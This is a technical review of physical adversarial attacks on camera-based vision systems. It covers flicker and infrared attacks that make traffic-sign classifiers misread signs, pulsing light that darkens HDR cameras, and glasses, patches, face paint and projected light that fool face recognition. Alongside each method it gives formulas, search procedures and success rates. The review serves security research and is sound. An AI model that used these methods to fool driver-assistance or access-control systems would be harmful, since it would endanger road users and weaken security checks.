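Suppose a rolling shutter starts each row 15 microseconds after the row above, and a lamp flickers at 1,000 Hz, so that it goes from bright to dark and back every 1,000 microseconds. The stripe pattern then repeats every

1,000 / 15 ≈ 67 rows

An image with 1,000 rows shows about 15 light and dark cycles.

The stripes also depend on the exposure time, t. Each row records the average light during its own exposure, and if t is exactly one flicker cycle, every row receives the same amount and the stripes vanish. For a lamp whose brightness follows a sine wave with frequency f, the fraction of the flicker's contrast that survives is

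|sin(πft)| / (πft)

At 1,000 Hz, an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds keeps 98 per cent of the stripes' contrast, and one of 0.5 milliseconds keeps 64 per cent. The stripes disappear at 1 millisecond, return faintly at 1.5 milliseconds with 21 per cent of the contrast, and disappear again at 2 milliseconds.

### A coffee mug that becomes perfume

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, designed a flicker whose stripes make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They lit an object with LEDs that could change colour and brightness very quickly. In their model the recorded image is

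I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y + δ)

where I_amb is the image under the ordinary room light and I_sig is the image that the LEDs alone would produce at full power. The function g gives the average LED signal during the exposure of row y, separately for red, green and blue. The offset δ is there because the attacker doesn't know when the camera will start a frame, and a different start moves all the stripes up or down.

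The search looks for the flicker that gives the classifier the highest average confidence in the target class across random timing offsets, viewpoints and colour errors. This is expectation over transformation with timing as an additional variable. The attack is white-box because the search uses the gradients of the classifier, ResNet-101.

Every pixel in a row receives the same flicker, so the attacker can only tint whole rows and cannot reach many target classes. Sayles and colleagues therefore first ran a short untargeted attack and chose their targets from the wrong classes the stripes tended to produce. Even then, success in simulation varied widely. The classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume and a street sign as a monitor in 99 per cent of simulated views, but a teddy bear as an eraser in 47 per cent and a rifle as binoculars in 35 per cent.

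The physical tests used phone photographs of a mug taken from many directions. The classifier labelled the mug as perfume in 84 per cent of 167 photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72 per cent of 194 photographs at 1/750 of a second. Without the attack signal, it identified the object correctly every time at the same exposures, so the short exposure alone did not cause the errors. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

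This limit comes from the phone's sensor, which had 3,024 rows and read one about every 10 microseconds. An exposure of 1/2000 of a second lasts as long as reading 50 rows, so the image can fit about 60 separate bands of colour. It can fit 23 at 1/750 of a second and fewer than 8 at 1/250.

Short exposures are common in bright light, but bright surroundings also make the LEDs' light less noticeable. In Sayles and colleagues' simulations, the average pixel value was 85 out of 255 under room light and 160 with the LEDs fully on, values chosen to match their physical set-up. Undoing the usual tone curve turns these values into about 0.09 and 0.36 of the maximum light, so the LEDs supplied roughly three times as much light as the room. At the same ratio, on an overcast day with 1,000 lux, the LEDs would have to add about 3,000 lux at the object. In a dim room the LEDs are easily bright enough,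 but a camera with automatic exposure tends to use a long exposure. Guesmi and colleagues also note that the effect depends on camera settings and lighting. Sayles and colleagues expect such attacks mainly indoors, for example from a compromised smart bulb near a doorbell camera.

### Stripes on a traffic sign

A moving car adds two difficulties. The stripes drift between frames, and the sign grows in the image as the car approaches. In the example above, a camera that takes 30 frames a second starts a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds, in which the lamp completes 33⅓ cycles. The stripes therefore move by a third of a cycle, or about 22 rows, between frames. The sign contains only 0.6 of a stripe cycle when it is 40 rows tall and 3 cycles when it is 200 rows tall, so a fixed flicker produces a different pattern at each distance.

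*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, an attack designed to overcome these difficulties. It adjusts the timing of the LEDs to the camera's operation and the vehicle's movement. In the best result from tests on real hardware, the recognition model gave a wrong class in 94 per cent of frames as the vehicle passed. The stability of the wrong label matters as much as the rate, because software that compares successive frames may reject a label that keeps changing. Unlike a sticker, GhostStripe has to obtain information about its target during the attack, because it adapts to the vehicle.

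### When merged exposures disagree

A camera that faces a dark road and a bright sky can't record both well in one exposure. Temporal HDR (high dynamic range) takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them. The short one preserves the sky and the long one the road. One common way to merge them estimates the brightness E of each point as

E = Σ w_j · (I_j / t_j) / Σ w_j

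where I_j is the value recorded in exposure j, t_j is the length of that exposure and w_j is its weight. Dividing by t_j puts the exposures on the same scale. The formula assumes that the light stayed the same throughout.

Ordinary LED traffic lights can flicker, so a light may be on during one exposure and off during the next, and the two exposures disagree. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) caused the same kind of disagreement deliberately by pointing a pulsing lamp at the camera, an attack they called FLASH. Longer exposures are more likely to catch a pulse, so the exposures receive unequal amounts of extra light.

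Adding light in this way can make the final picture darker. Suppose three equally weighted exposures each correctly measure a point's brightness as 1. If a pulse adds 30 to the measurement from the long exposure, the estimate becomes (1 + 1 + 31)/3 = 11. Tone mapping may then darken the picture as if the whole scene were much brighter than it is.

The pulse may instead saturate the long exposure, so the software ignores that exposure. Domeke and colleagues cite a sensor with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A dark part of the road that produces a signal of 100 in the longest exposure produces 12.5 in the middle one and 1.6 in the shortest. Without the longest exposure, the camera has to reconstruct the road from signals that may be close to the noise level.

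The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera and enough light, but no access to the device or knowledge of how it merges exposures. FLASH damages the picture without optimising anything against a recognition model, and it can't make the model output a particular label.

### What the pulses did to eight cameras

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away, and an eighth in a parked car. Each indoor camera filmed the scene without the lamp, with a steady light of matched strength, with flashes at random frequencies, and with FLASH. The steady light shows what brightness alone does, and the random flashes show what flashing does without the attack's regular timing.

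The table gives the share of FLASH frames that were much darker than the corresponding control frames. "Severe" means at least 50 per cent darker and "extreme" at least 80 per cent.

| Camera | Severe, against steady light | Extreme, against steady light | Severe, against random flashes | Extreme, against random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
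| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, Raspberry Pi AI Camera, onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the iPhone's frames darkened severely, but its median frame was more than three times as bright as under steady light. When the baseline was random flashing instead of steady light, the rate of extreme darkening was about half as high, so the result depends heavily on the choice of control. On the onn camera, the picture as a whole hardly changed, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 48.8 per cent.

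"Extreme darkening" compares FLASH with a scene lit by the control lamp. The Wyze security camera's median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. A frame 80 per cent darker than 68.2 has a brightness of 13.6, still above the level with no lamp. The percentages therefore don't mean that FLASH blacked out a third or half of an otherwise visible video. Surprisingly, the picture was slightly darker under FLASH than with no lamp, even though the FLASH lamp was shining towards the camera.

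Better evidence for the Wyze is that it switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when visibility is poor, in all 10 trials with FLASH. It did so in none of the 10 trials with steady light or the 10 with random flashes, so the regular timing of the pulses probably caused the response.

The test is less conclusive about whether temporal HDR is the cause. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, yet it had more severely darkened frames than the HDR-capable Module 3 in both comparisons. Commercial cameras don't reveal their separate exposures, so Domeke and colleagues could not observe the merging fail. Extreme darkening was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze than on the HQ Camera, which fits their explanation, but automatic exposure may have contributed.

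Ambient light sharply weakened the effect. On the iPhone, FLASH changed the median brightness by 60 units in darkness, but by only 6 at 27 lux and 5 at 239 lux, light levels well below those in an office. Moving the lamp from two to eight metres away reduced the change from 61 units to 13. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8 per cent even at the closest distance. FLASH therefore works mainly at night and at short distances.

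### The parked car

The eighth platform was a comma 3X, a camera unit that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car stayed parked outdoors, with the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera at lens height. OpenPilot displayed a green path when there was no obstacle and a red, blocked path when an object was in the way and the lamp was off, but it displayed neither path under FLASH.

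The recorded video shows less uniform damage. The region around a traffic cone was at least 50 per cent darker than in the control in 23 of 100 frames, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8 per cent in the worst frame. But the regions around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby, and the pedestrian's measured contrast increased.

This test had no steady-light control, so a lamp shining continuously three metres in front of the lens might also have removed the path from the display. Some frames contained a dark horizontal band, which a rolling shutter produces when a pulse lights some rows and misses others. At least part of the disturbance may therefore have little to do with merging exposures. Domeke and colleagues did not examine OpenPilot's internal decisions, and they don't claim that it failed to detect the objects or would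 have steered or braked wrongly.

### Flare, ghosts and emergency lights

The glare in the car test comes from reflections inside the camera lens. The lens contains several pieces of glass, and each surface reflects a little of the light that should pass through. Light that bounces twice travels towards the sensor again and lands in the wrong place. Photographers call the result "flare" if it is a diffuse haze and a "ghost" if it is a distinct spot.

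If each surface reflects 1 per cent, a ghost has only 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth, of the source's light. This is too faint to see when the source is an ordinary object, but a lamp or projector pointed at the lens can be thousands of times as bright as the objects around it, which makes the ghost visible. Ghosts often appear on the opposite side of the image centre from the source, so a light at the roadside can affect a part of the picture away from the light itself.

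In 2020 Man, Li and Gerdes used ghosts from lens flare in an attack called GhostImage. They aimed a projector at the camera so that the ghost carried a pattern, to create a false object or change how a classifier labelled a real one. The projector doesn't have to light the object, as it does in OPAD and SLAP, and the attacker doesn't have to touch the lens. But ghosts move when the camera turns, and their shape depends on the lens. Domeke and colleagues group GhostImage with attacks that must place a pattern in a particular part of the image, whereas FLASH only has to reach the camera.

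Flashing lights can disturb a detector even without an attack. Feldman, Nassi and co-authors described such a failure near police cars, ambulances and fire engines and named it PaniCar. The detector's confidence that it sees a car rises and falls with the emergency lights, sometimes dropping below the threshold for reporting it. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a car whose score swings between 0.4 and 0.8 is detected in some frames and missed in others. An attacker could exploit the same weakness with similar lights.

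Software that tracks the car using earlier frames can keep following it through a short gap in detection. If the detection score stays low for several flashes in a row, the software may lose track of the car.

### Why a camera sees infrared

People see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) explains that typical camera sensors also respond to near infrared between about 780 and 1,000 nanometres. The colour filters over the pixels don't block infrared evenly, so the camera records it as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor.

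An infrared cutoff filter in front of the sensor removes this light and restores natural colours. Some cameras omit the filter because infrared helps them see at night. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) adds that a filter costs money and can make lane markings harder to detect. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that many modern cars, such as the Tesla Model 3, have no filter, but the researchers did not attack a production car. Infrared attacks on face recognition exploit the same sensitivity, though many face-recognition cameras are designed to rely on infrared.

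Earlier work had used infrared LEDs to imitate traffic signals. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato and colleagues targeted signs instead, reflecting an infrared laser off the sign and into the car's camera. Drivers could not see the spot. Kühr and colleagues classify the attack as one that transfers between models and that an attacker can switch on from a distance. One drawback is that lasers can injure eyes. Another, according to Zimmer and colleagues, is that a large spot of light offers few features to adjust, so an attacker could cause an error but not choose which one.

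### Choosing the wrong sign with infrared

Zimmer and colleagues needed a more detailed pattern for a targeted attack. They shone an infrared lamp at the sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the infrared light, so the camera records normal colours in the parts of the sign they shade and shifted colours everywhere else.

They modelled the shift as

new value of colour c = v_c + ρ_c · v_red

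where v_c is the value without the lamp and v_red is the red value at the same pixel. The factor ρ_c is largest for red and becomes smaller as the surroundings get brighter. If ρ for red is 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, a white area with a red value of 120 rises to 180, but a black digit with a value of 20 rises only to 30. The model assumes that a surface that reflects red light well also reflects infrared well. This needn't hold for every paint, although the formula came from measurements on real signs.

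The attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. The search starts with squares in random positions and repeatedly moves some of them, many at first and fewer later. It keeps a new arrangement only if it brings the target class closer to being the top prediction. In digital tests on German signs, the attack made the classifier read stop signs as speed limits in 76.4 per cent of cases with simulated ambient light of 10 lux, 69.2 per cent at 2,000 lux and 15.1 per cent at 4,000 lux.

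The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, with the lamp two metres from the sign and a camera without an infrared filter. In most stationary tests, the camera was four metres down the road. In the driving tests, the car approached from 30 metres away. The stationary rates are shares of ten patterns, and the driving rates are shares of video frames.

| Attacker's aim | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
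|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign missed by a detector | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In the stationary tests, one failed pattern changes the rate by 10 percentage points, so the two lower outdoor figures represent three failures between them. In the driving tests, the untargeted attack, for which any wrong sign counted as a success, did worse than the targeted ones, although it should be easier. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the variation to small differences in the car's path and to changes over several hours of testing. Differences of 10 points between rows therefore mean little.

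The high rates during the approach matter more than their exact order. In one video, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 162 of 163 frames, so a system that looks for sudden label changes would have found almost nothing suspicious.

Nine of ten patterns also worked with a second camera. In digital tests on sign classifiers, patterns designed for one network succeeded on another in roughly 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and on the original network in more than 95 per cent. These tests used untargeted attacks in very dim simulated light, so they don't show how often a pattern designed to produce a particular wrong answer would produce it on another network. Headlights made no significant difference to the physical attack at four to nine metres. European rules limit headlights to about 22 lux at the sign's height from nine metres away, far less than the ambient light in the physical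 tests.

### A spinning infrared display

The printed film is static. To change the pattern without replacing anything, Kühr and colleagues mounted a spinning blade with infrared LEDs in front of the sign. Advertising displays use visible LEDs in the same way. The blade turns so fast that the eye merges its positions, an effect called persistence of vision. Whether the infrared LEDs are on or off, a person sees little more than a faint blur over the sign, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright shape when they are on.

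The camera captures the whole shape only if the exposure lasts at least one full turn of the blade. A blade that turns 30 times a second takes 33 milliseconds per turn. In a one-millisecond exposure it moves through only 11 degrees, so the camera records a thin slice of the shape. The attack therefore needs long exposures, which would erase the stripes used by Sayles and colleagues. Kühr and colleagues could not use it in bright daylight and tested it indoors and at night.

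The researchers used a black-box method in simulation to choose the display's position. The program placed a photographed disc of infrared light at many points on a picture of the sign, varied the disc's size, brightness and angle, and counted the errors at each point. The researchers then filmed real signs fitted with a display 30 centimetres wide, for 30 seconds at each distance. The table gives the share of frames in which the classifier misread the sign when the display showed a full circle. The first figure in each cell is for the indoor test and the second for the night test with car headlights.

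| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt small | 40.7%, 73.4% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 30 km/h limit, ResNet-50 | 3.3%, 100% | 76.7%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 56.0%, 100% |
| 30 km/h limit, ConvNeXt small | 4.1%, 87.9% | 83.5%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

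With the blade spinning and its LEDs off, both classifiers labelled every image correctly, so the infrared light caused the errors. The disc's position mattered most at short range. When the researchers moved it to a part of the stop sign that the simulation had ranked as ineffective, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 100 to 1.5 per cent at five metres but stayed at 100 per cent at 20 metres.

The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles", a German sign with a red ring and a blank white centre. A 30 km/h sign looks much like that when a bright disc hides the number. The attack probably works partly by covering the information on the sign, and less by exploiting peculiarities of one network, which would help explain why it transfers well to other networks.

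Kühr and colleagues ran the same stop-sign videos through ten more models, for a total of twelve. At 20 metres, eight of the ten misread or missed the sign in every frame. Of the other two, ConvNeXt base failed in 13 per cent of frames and the detector Faster R-CNN in none. One of the eight, a version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, also made errors at that distance with the LEDs off, so its result is less informative. At five metres, eight of the ten made no errors, and the other two erred in fewer than 10 per cent of frames.

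In a car park, the researchers then used a portable display half as wide and drove towards a 30 km/h sign five times, starting 30 metres away and going no faster than 10 km/h. ConvNeXt small misread the sign in 79 to 86 per cent of frames, ResNet-50 in 28 to 64 per cent and ConvNeXt base in 23 to 60 per cent. These figures combine near and far views, but in stationary tests with the same display, ResNet-50 misread the sign in every frame at 10 to 20 metres and in none at five metres. A slow car might therefore still read the sign correctly before passing it, but a faster one would have less time to react.

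The attack has no effect on a camera that blocks infrared. When Kühr and colleagues repeated the test using the same type of sensor with an infrared cutoff filter, both classifiers labelled every image correctly. They also built a version with visible LEDs, whose light the filter can't block. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused errors in every frame at all four distances, whereas red, green and yellow ones caused none at five metres. Drivers can see the coloured light, so this version lacks the main advantage of infrared.

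## Glasses, patches and projected light against face recognition

A face is a harder surface to attack than a traffic sign because it curves and moves. Most face matchers compare two embeddings and apply a threshold, so the attacker has to change a similarity score instead of a class.

### Losses for dodging and impersonation

Write f(x) for the embedding of a face image x, and s for the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The pattern on the attacker's face is δ, and t is a random change of pose, distance or light. To dodge recognition, the attacker solves

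minimise over δ: E_t [ s(f(t(x + δ)), f(x_own)) ]

where x_own is the attacker's own enrolled photograph. To impersonate someone, the attacker solves

minimise over δ: −E_t [ s(f(t(x + δ)), f(x_target)) ]

where x_target shows the other person. The average over t is expectation over transformation.

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because the attacker has to change the score by more. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.40, and the attacker's bare face scores 0.65 against their own photograph and 0.05 against the target's. A dodger has to lower the first score by 0.25, while an impersonator has to raise the second by 0.35.

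The direction of the change matters even more than its size. Suppose the attacker's embedding has length 1 and the pattern adds a component of length 1.5 at right angles to it, giving a new embedding of length √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.80. If the added component is unrelated to the enrolled photograph, the attacker's own score falls from 0.65 to 0.65/1.80 ≈ 0.36. That is low enough for dodging to succeed, and almost any direction would work.

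For the impersonator, the score against the target is (0.05 + 1.5c)/1.80, where c is the cosine of the angle between the added component and the target's embedding. The score exceeds 0.40 only if c is above about 0.45. A random direction in an embedding of 512 numbers typically has a c of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04, so the impersonator has to steer the change towards the target's embedding.

A stricter threshold widens the gap between dodging and impersonation. At τ = 0.50, dodging requires a change of only 0.15, while impersonation requires 0.45. Operators who raise the threshold to keep impostors out therefore make dodging easier.

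*SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches designed on one network have low success rates at impersonation when used on another. Its method starts from a blend of the attacker's and target's faces and uses a diffusion model to push the patch's features towards the target's. On two standard photograph collections, the researchers report an average improvement of 45.66 per cent in the success rate over the best earlier method, with about 40 per cent fewer queries. The attack requires the matcher to return its embeddings, not just a decision.

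### The eyeglass frames of 2016

The printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers first used digital attacks that could change the whole face. These always worked, and they changed each pixel by only 1.7 on average. However, printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have obscured such small changes. The researchers therefore put a much stronger pattern on frames that covered about 6.5 per cent of the image.

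Their networks did not compare embeddings but chose a name from a fixed list. If g_k(x) is the network's output for person k, the loss for person c is

loss(x, c) = −log( exp(g_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(g_k(x)) )

The loss is small when the network gives c a high probability. An impersonator minimises the loss for the target's identity, while a dodger maximises it for their own. Sharif and colleagues summed the loss over many photographs of the wearer and added the penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns.

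Three of the researchers wore the frames. One network could recognize 10 people and the other 143, and both could recognize the three wearers. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed their pose slightly. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack worked. In the last column, an attack counted only if the network's probability for the target also exceeded a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger.

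| Wearer and network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 people | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B, 10 people | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C, 10 people | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| A, 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, 143 people | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C, 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, a 41-year-old man was misidentified as the actress Milla Jovovich. Wearer C could not evade recognition by the smaller network until he put on larger frames. He was the only person who wore glasses in its training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

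The fixed list of names made the attacks easier than they would be against open-set matching, where most people who pass the camera may not be enrolled. A dodger succeeded if any other name scored higher, and an impersonator only needed the target's name to outscore the other 9 or 142. An open-set matcher can reject a face as unknown, so an impersonator must also reach a minimum similarity. The threshold in the last column partly reproduces this requirement, and it reduced two of the six impersonation rates to zero.

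The attackers also had full access to both networks. No photo session used plain frames of the same shape, so the dodging rates may include errors that any thick frames would cause. In a 2019 follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the frames and reported that these frames were more robust and less conspicuous.

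### Hats, masks, make-up and textured 3D surfaces

Later attacks used larger areas of the face and modelled its shape. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reviews many of them. AdvHat puts a sticker on a hat, which offers more space than spectacle frames and leaves most of the skin uncovered. PadvFace puts the sticker on the face and simulates how it bends and how printing and lighting change its colours.

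Adversarial Mask prints a pattern on a fabric face mask. During design, a program fits a simulated mask to the contours of each face, so the pattern accounts for curvature. The same pattern works for many wearers. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, cite an average drop of 0.554 in the similarity score from the matcher ArcFace. A drop of that size would lower the dodger's score in the invented example above from 0.65 to about 0.10.

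Make-up follows the shape of the face and attracts less attention than a sticker. AdvMakeup generates eye shadow, and ImU uses lipstick to impersonate another person. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that ImU needs photographs of both people and a new optimisation for every user.

To improve transfer to unknown models, several methods force the pattern to resemble part of a real face, because different models are more likely to treat face-like patterns alike. GenAP does this by searching only among patches that a face-generating network can produce.

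AT3D applies a similar idea to solid objects that the attacker 3D-prints and wears on the face. It uses a morphable model, which describes a face as an average face plus a weighted sum of standard variations:

face = average + Σ_i a_i · v_i

Each v_i is one way in which faces differ, and a_i is the weight given to it. AT3D optimises these weights instead of moving thousands of surface points independently. Wei and colleagues write that this speeds up the search, avoids poor solutions and improves transfer. The design includes curvature from the start, but the attacker needs a 3D printer, and the object has to fit the face closely.

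### A forehead patch designed from similarity scores

GaP, the patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues presented in 2025, is a grey, symmetrical rectangle for the forehead. Its design needs no gradients, only the similarity scores that a matcher returns. From two photographs A and B of one person, the search computes

L(P) = Σ_{x,y ∈ {A,B}} s(f(x with patch P), f(y))

and tries to make this sum as small as possible. It starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random soft blobs, keeps the one that lowers the sum the most, and repeats. Kaznacheev and colleagues put the number of queries at about 10,000 in one place and about 20,000 in another.

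The patch was designed on ArcFace and then tested on two other open-source matchers. The table gives the results for digitally added patches on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. Each figure is the share of same-person image pairs that the matcher no longer accepted.

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
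| Part of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect on ArcFace, but a piece of someone else's forehead alone fooled FaceNet in 68.2 per cent of cases. GaP's high success rate on FaceNet is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears.

In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors. The matcher searched for each face in a database that included ten reference photographs of every participant. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63.4 to 71.6 per cent of frames and FaceNet in 92.0 to 99.4 per cent, depending on the database and the light. The higher rates came from the larger database, CelebA, which contains more strangers who might score higher than the wearer.

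Kaznacheev and colleagues report no physical results for a bare forehead or a plain patch, so it is unknown how many of these errors are due to the pattern. They list controlled indoor conditions as a limitation, although they also report outdoor results. They concede that people would probably notice the patch.

### Painted stripes and chevrons

Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on their face to avoid recognition. They restricted the search to stripes and chevrons and varied only the width, angle and colours. Their program overlaid each pattern on photographs from LFW and adjusted it to lower the similarity between images of the same person. In some searches, they allowed only colours from a fixed list.

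The researchers then painted the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. They tested whether ten open-source matchers recognised photographs as showing the same person.

| Face paint | Average accuracy | Lowest for any matcher | Highest for any matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Optimised stripes, restricted colours | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |
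| Optimised chevrons, free colours | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

The random pattern, which serves as a control, caused about a quarter as much accuracy loss as the chevrons, so most of the chevrons' effect came from the optimisation. But individual networks differed widely from the average. One version of FaceNet failed in about half of the comparisons, while the larger standard networks and the transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90 per cent accuracy.

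In simulation, where an image generator added the same chevrons to photographs, average accuracy had fallen much further, to 26.2 per cent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that their photographs of painted faces were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which makes recognition easy. They expect the paint to work better when a system searches a very large database, but they did not test this.

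### Light projected onto the face

A projector can change the pattern for each target and leaves nothing on the skin. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues tested projected patterns on 50 people in a room with fixed lighting (*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, 2020).

Calibration has to correct both the position and the colour of the projected pattern. For the position, software finds the same facial features, such as the eyes, in the camera's view and the projector's view and calculates how one maps to the other. For the colour, let G describe how the projector reproduces a colour and C how the camera records it. To make the camera record the pattern h, the attacker sends the projector

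(C ∘ G)⁻¹(h)

which reverses both distortions. This assumes that the camera's response to two lights together is the sum of its responses to each, which tone mapping makes only approximately true. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the correction from colours projected onto a white background, and adjusted brightness and colour by hand if necessary.

Skin reflects some colours more strongly than others. In an invented example, skin that reflects 60 per cent of red light and 30 per cent of blue returns twice as much red as blue when lit equally by both. The face is also curved, so light striking its side at 60 degrees from the perpendicular spreads over twice the area and is half as strong as light striking head-on.

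Expectation over transformation calculates the loss separately for each simulated head position. To save time, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the transformed images and calculated the loss only for that average and the original image. This is less exact, because the camera will never record the averaged image, but it lets the attacker compute a pattern on the spot.

They designed the patterns with full access to two open-source matchers, FaceNet and SphereFace. Against an unnamed commercial system, they used patterns designed to fool FaceNet. The threshold allowed a false match rate of 0.01 per cent.

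| Aim | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonate the five most similar people in LFW | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Dodge recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These are shares of attempts, each lasting about 30 seconds, and an impersonation attempt counted as successful if any captured image passed the threshold. If the system made 300 comparisons per attempt, each with an independent 0.3 per cent chance of passing, about 59 per cent of attempts would succeed, close to the 15 of 25 on the commercial system. The share of successful frames may therefore have been very small. The light probably still had a real effect, because ordinary false matches at a rate of 0.01 per cent would make only about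 3 per cent of attempts succeed.

The dodging results are harder to interpret. If a single image below the threshold was enough to count as a success there too, a turned head or a blurred frame could have produced one, and Nguyen and colleagues report no trials with plain light. They found that strong room light could overpower the projection, as it did on stop signs, and that with too much projected light the system could fail to detect a face at all.

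In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) modelled the steps that the feasibility study had simplified. They generated three-dimensional textures and added a function for how skin reflects projected light. They also simulated the camera's image signal processor so that the pattern would survive different imaging conditions. According to Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey, the reflection function includes ambient light, and a morphable model aligns the texture with the face. Liu and colleagues argue that a projector is more practical than a mask because it leaves the face uncovered and can switch between targets.

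*Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) also accounts for the projector's limitations. Similarity scores fell by an average of only 14 per cent from the digital to the physical attack. The number of successful attacks may fall by a different percentage, because success depends on whether each score stays above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, an impersonator would still pass if their score fell from 0.50 to 0.43, but not if it fell from 0.45 to 0.39.

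Projected light can also mislead systems that measure the shape of a face. Some of these systems project a known pattern of stripes and calculate depth from how the face distorts it. In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li et al. (2023) used light to add false points to the reconstructed face. They report a high success rate, even with random head movements.

### Commercial services and phones

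*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes many experiments in which researchers photographed the wearer with their own camera and sent the picture to a commercial online service, such as Face++ or Microsoft's. This tests the matcher but not the camera or the liveness check of a phone or door. A few groups tried to unlock actual phones, including an iPhone 11 and a Galaxy S10.

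Sharif and colleagues tested Face++ only digitally. They trained the service to recognise ten people, edited coloured glasses frames into photographs and chose the colours using only the three names and scores that Face++ returned. All four impersonations worked in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. Randomly coloured frames were enough for dodging on several images, so a test needs unoptimised frames as a control.

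GaP needs far more queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a limit of 20 requests a minute for the free version of Microsoft's service, at which 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. At the default paid rate of ten requests a second, the same queries would take about 17 minutes. However, they queried ArcFace and leave open whether the patch works on commercial systems.

Wei and colleagues make the broadest claim about commercial products, reporting that AT3D's printed surfaces got past four anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These are counts of products, not attempts, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

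Several participants in the face-paint study said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not measure this, but suggest that a strict threshold was the cause. Locking out the owner is also a less worrying failure than letting someone else in.

### Dodging as privacy protection and as a security risk

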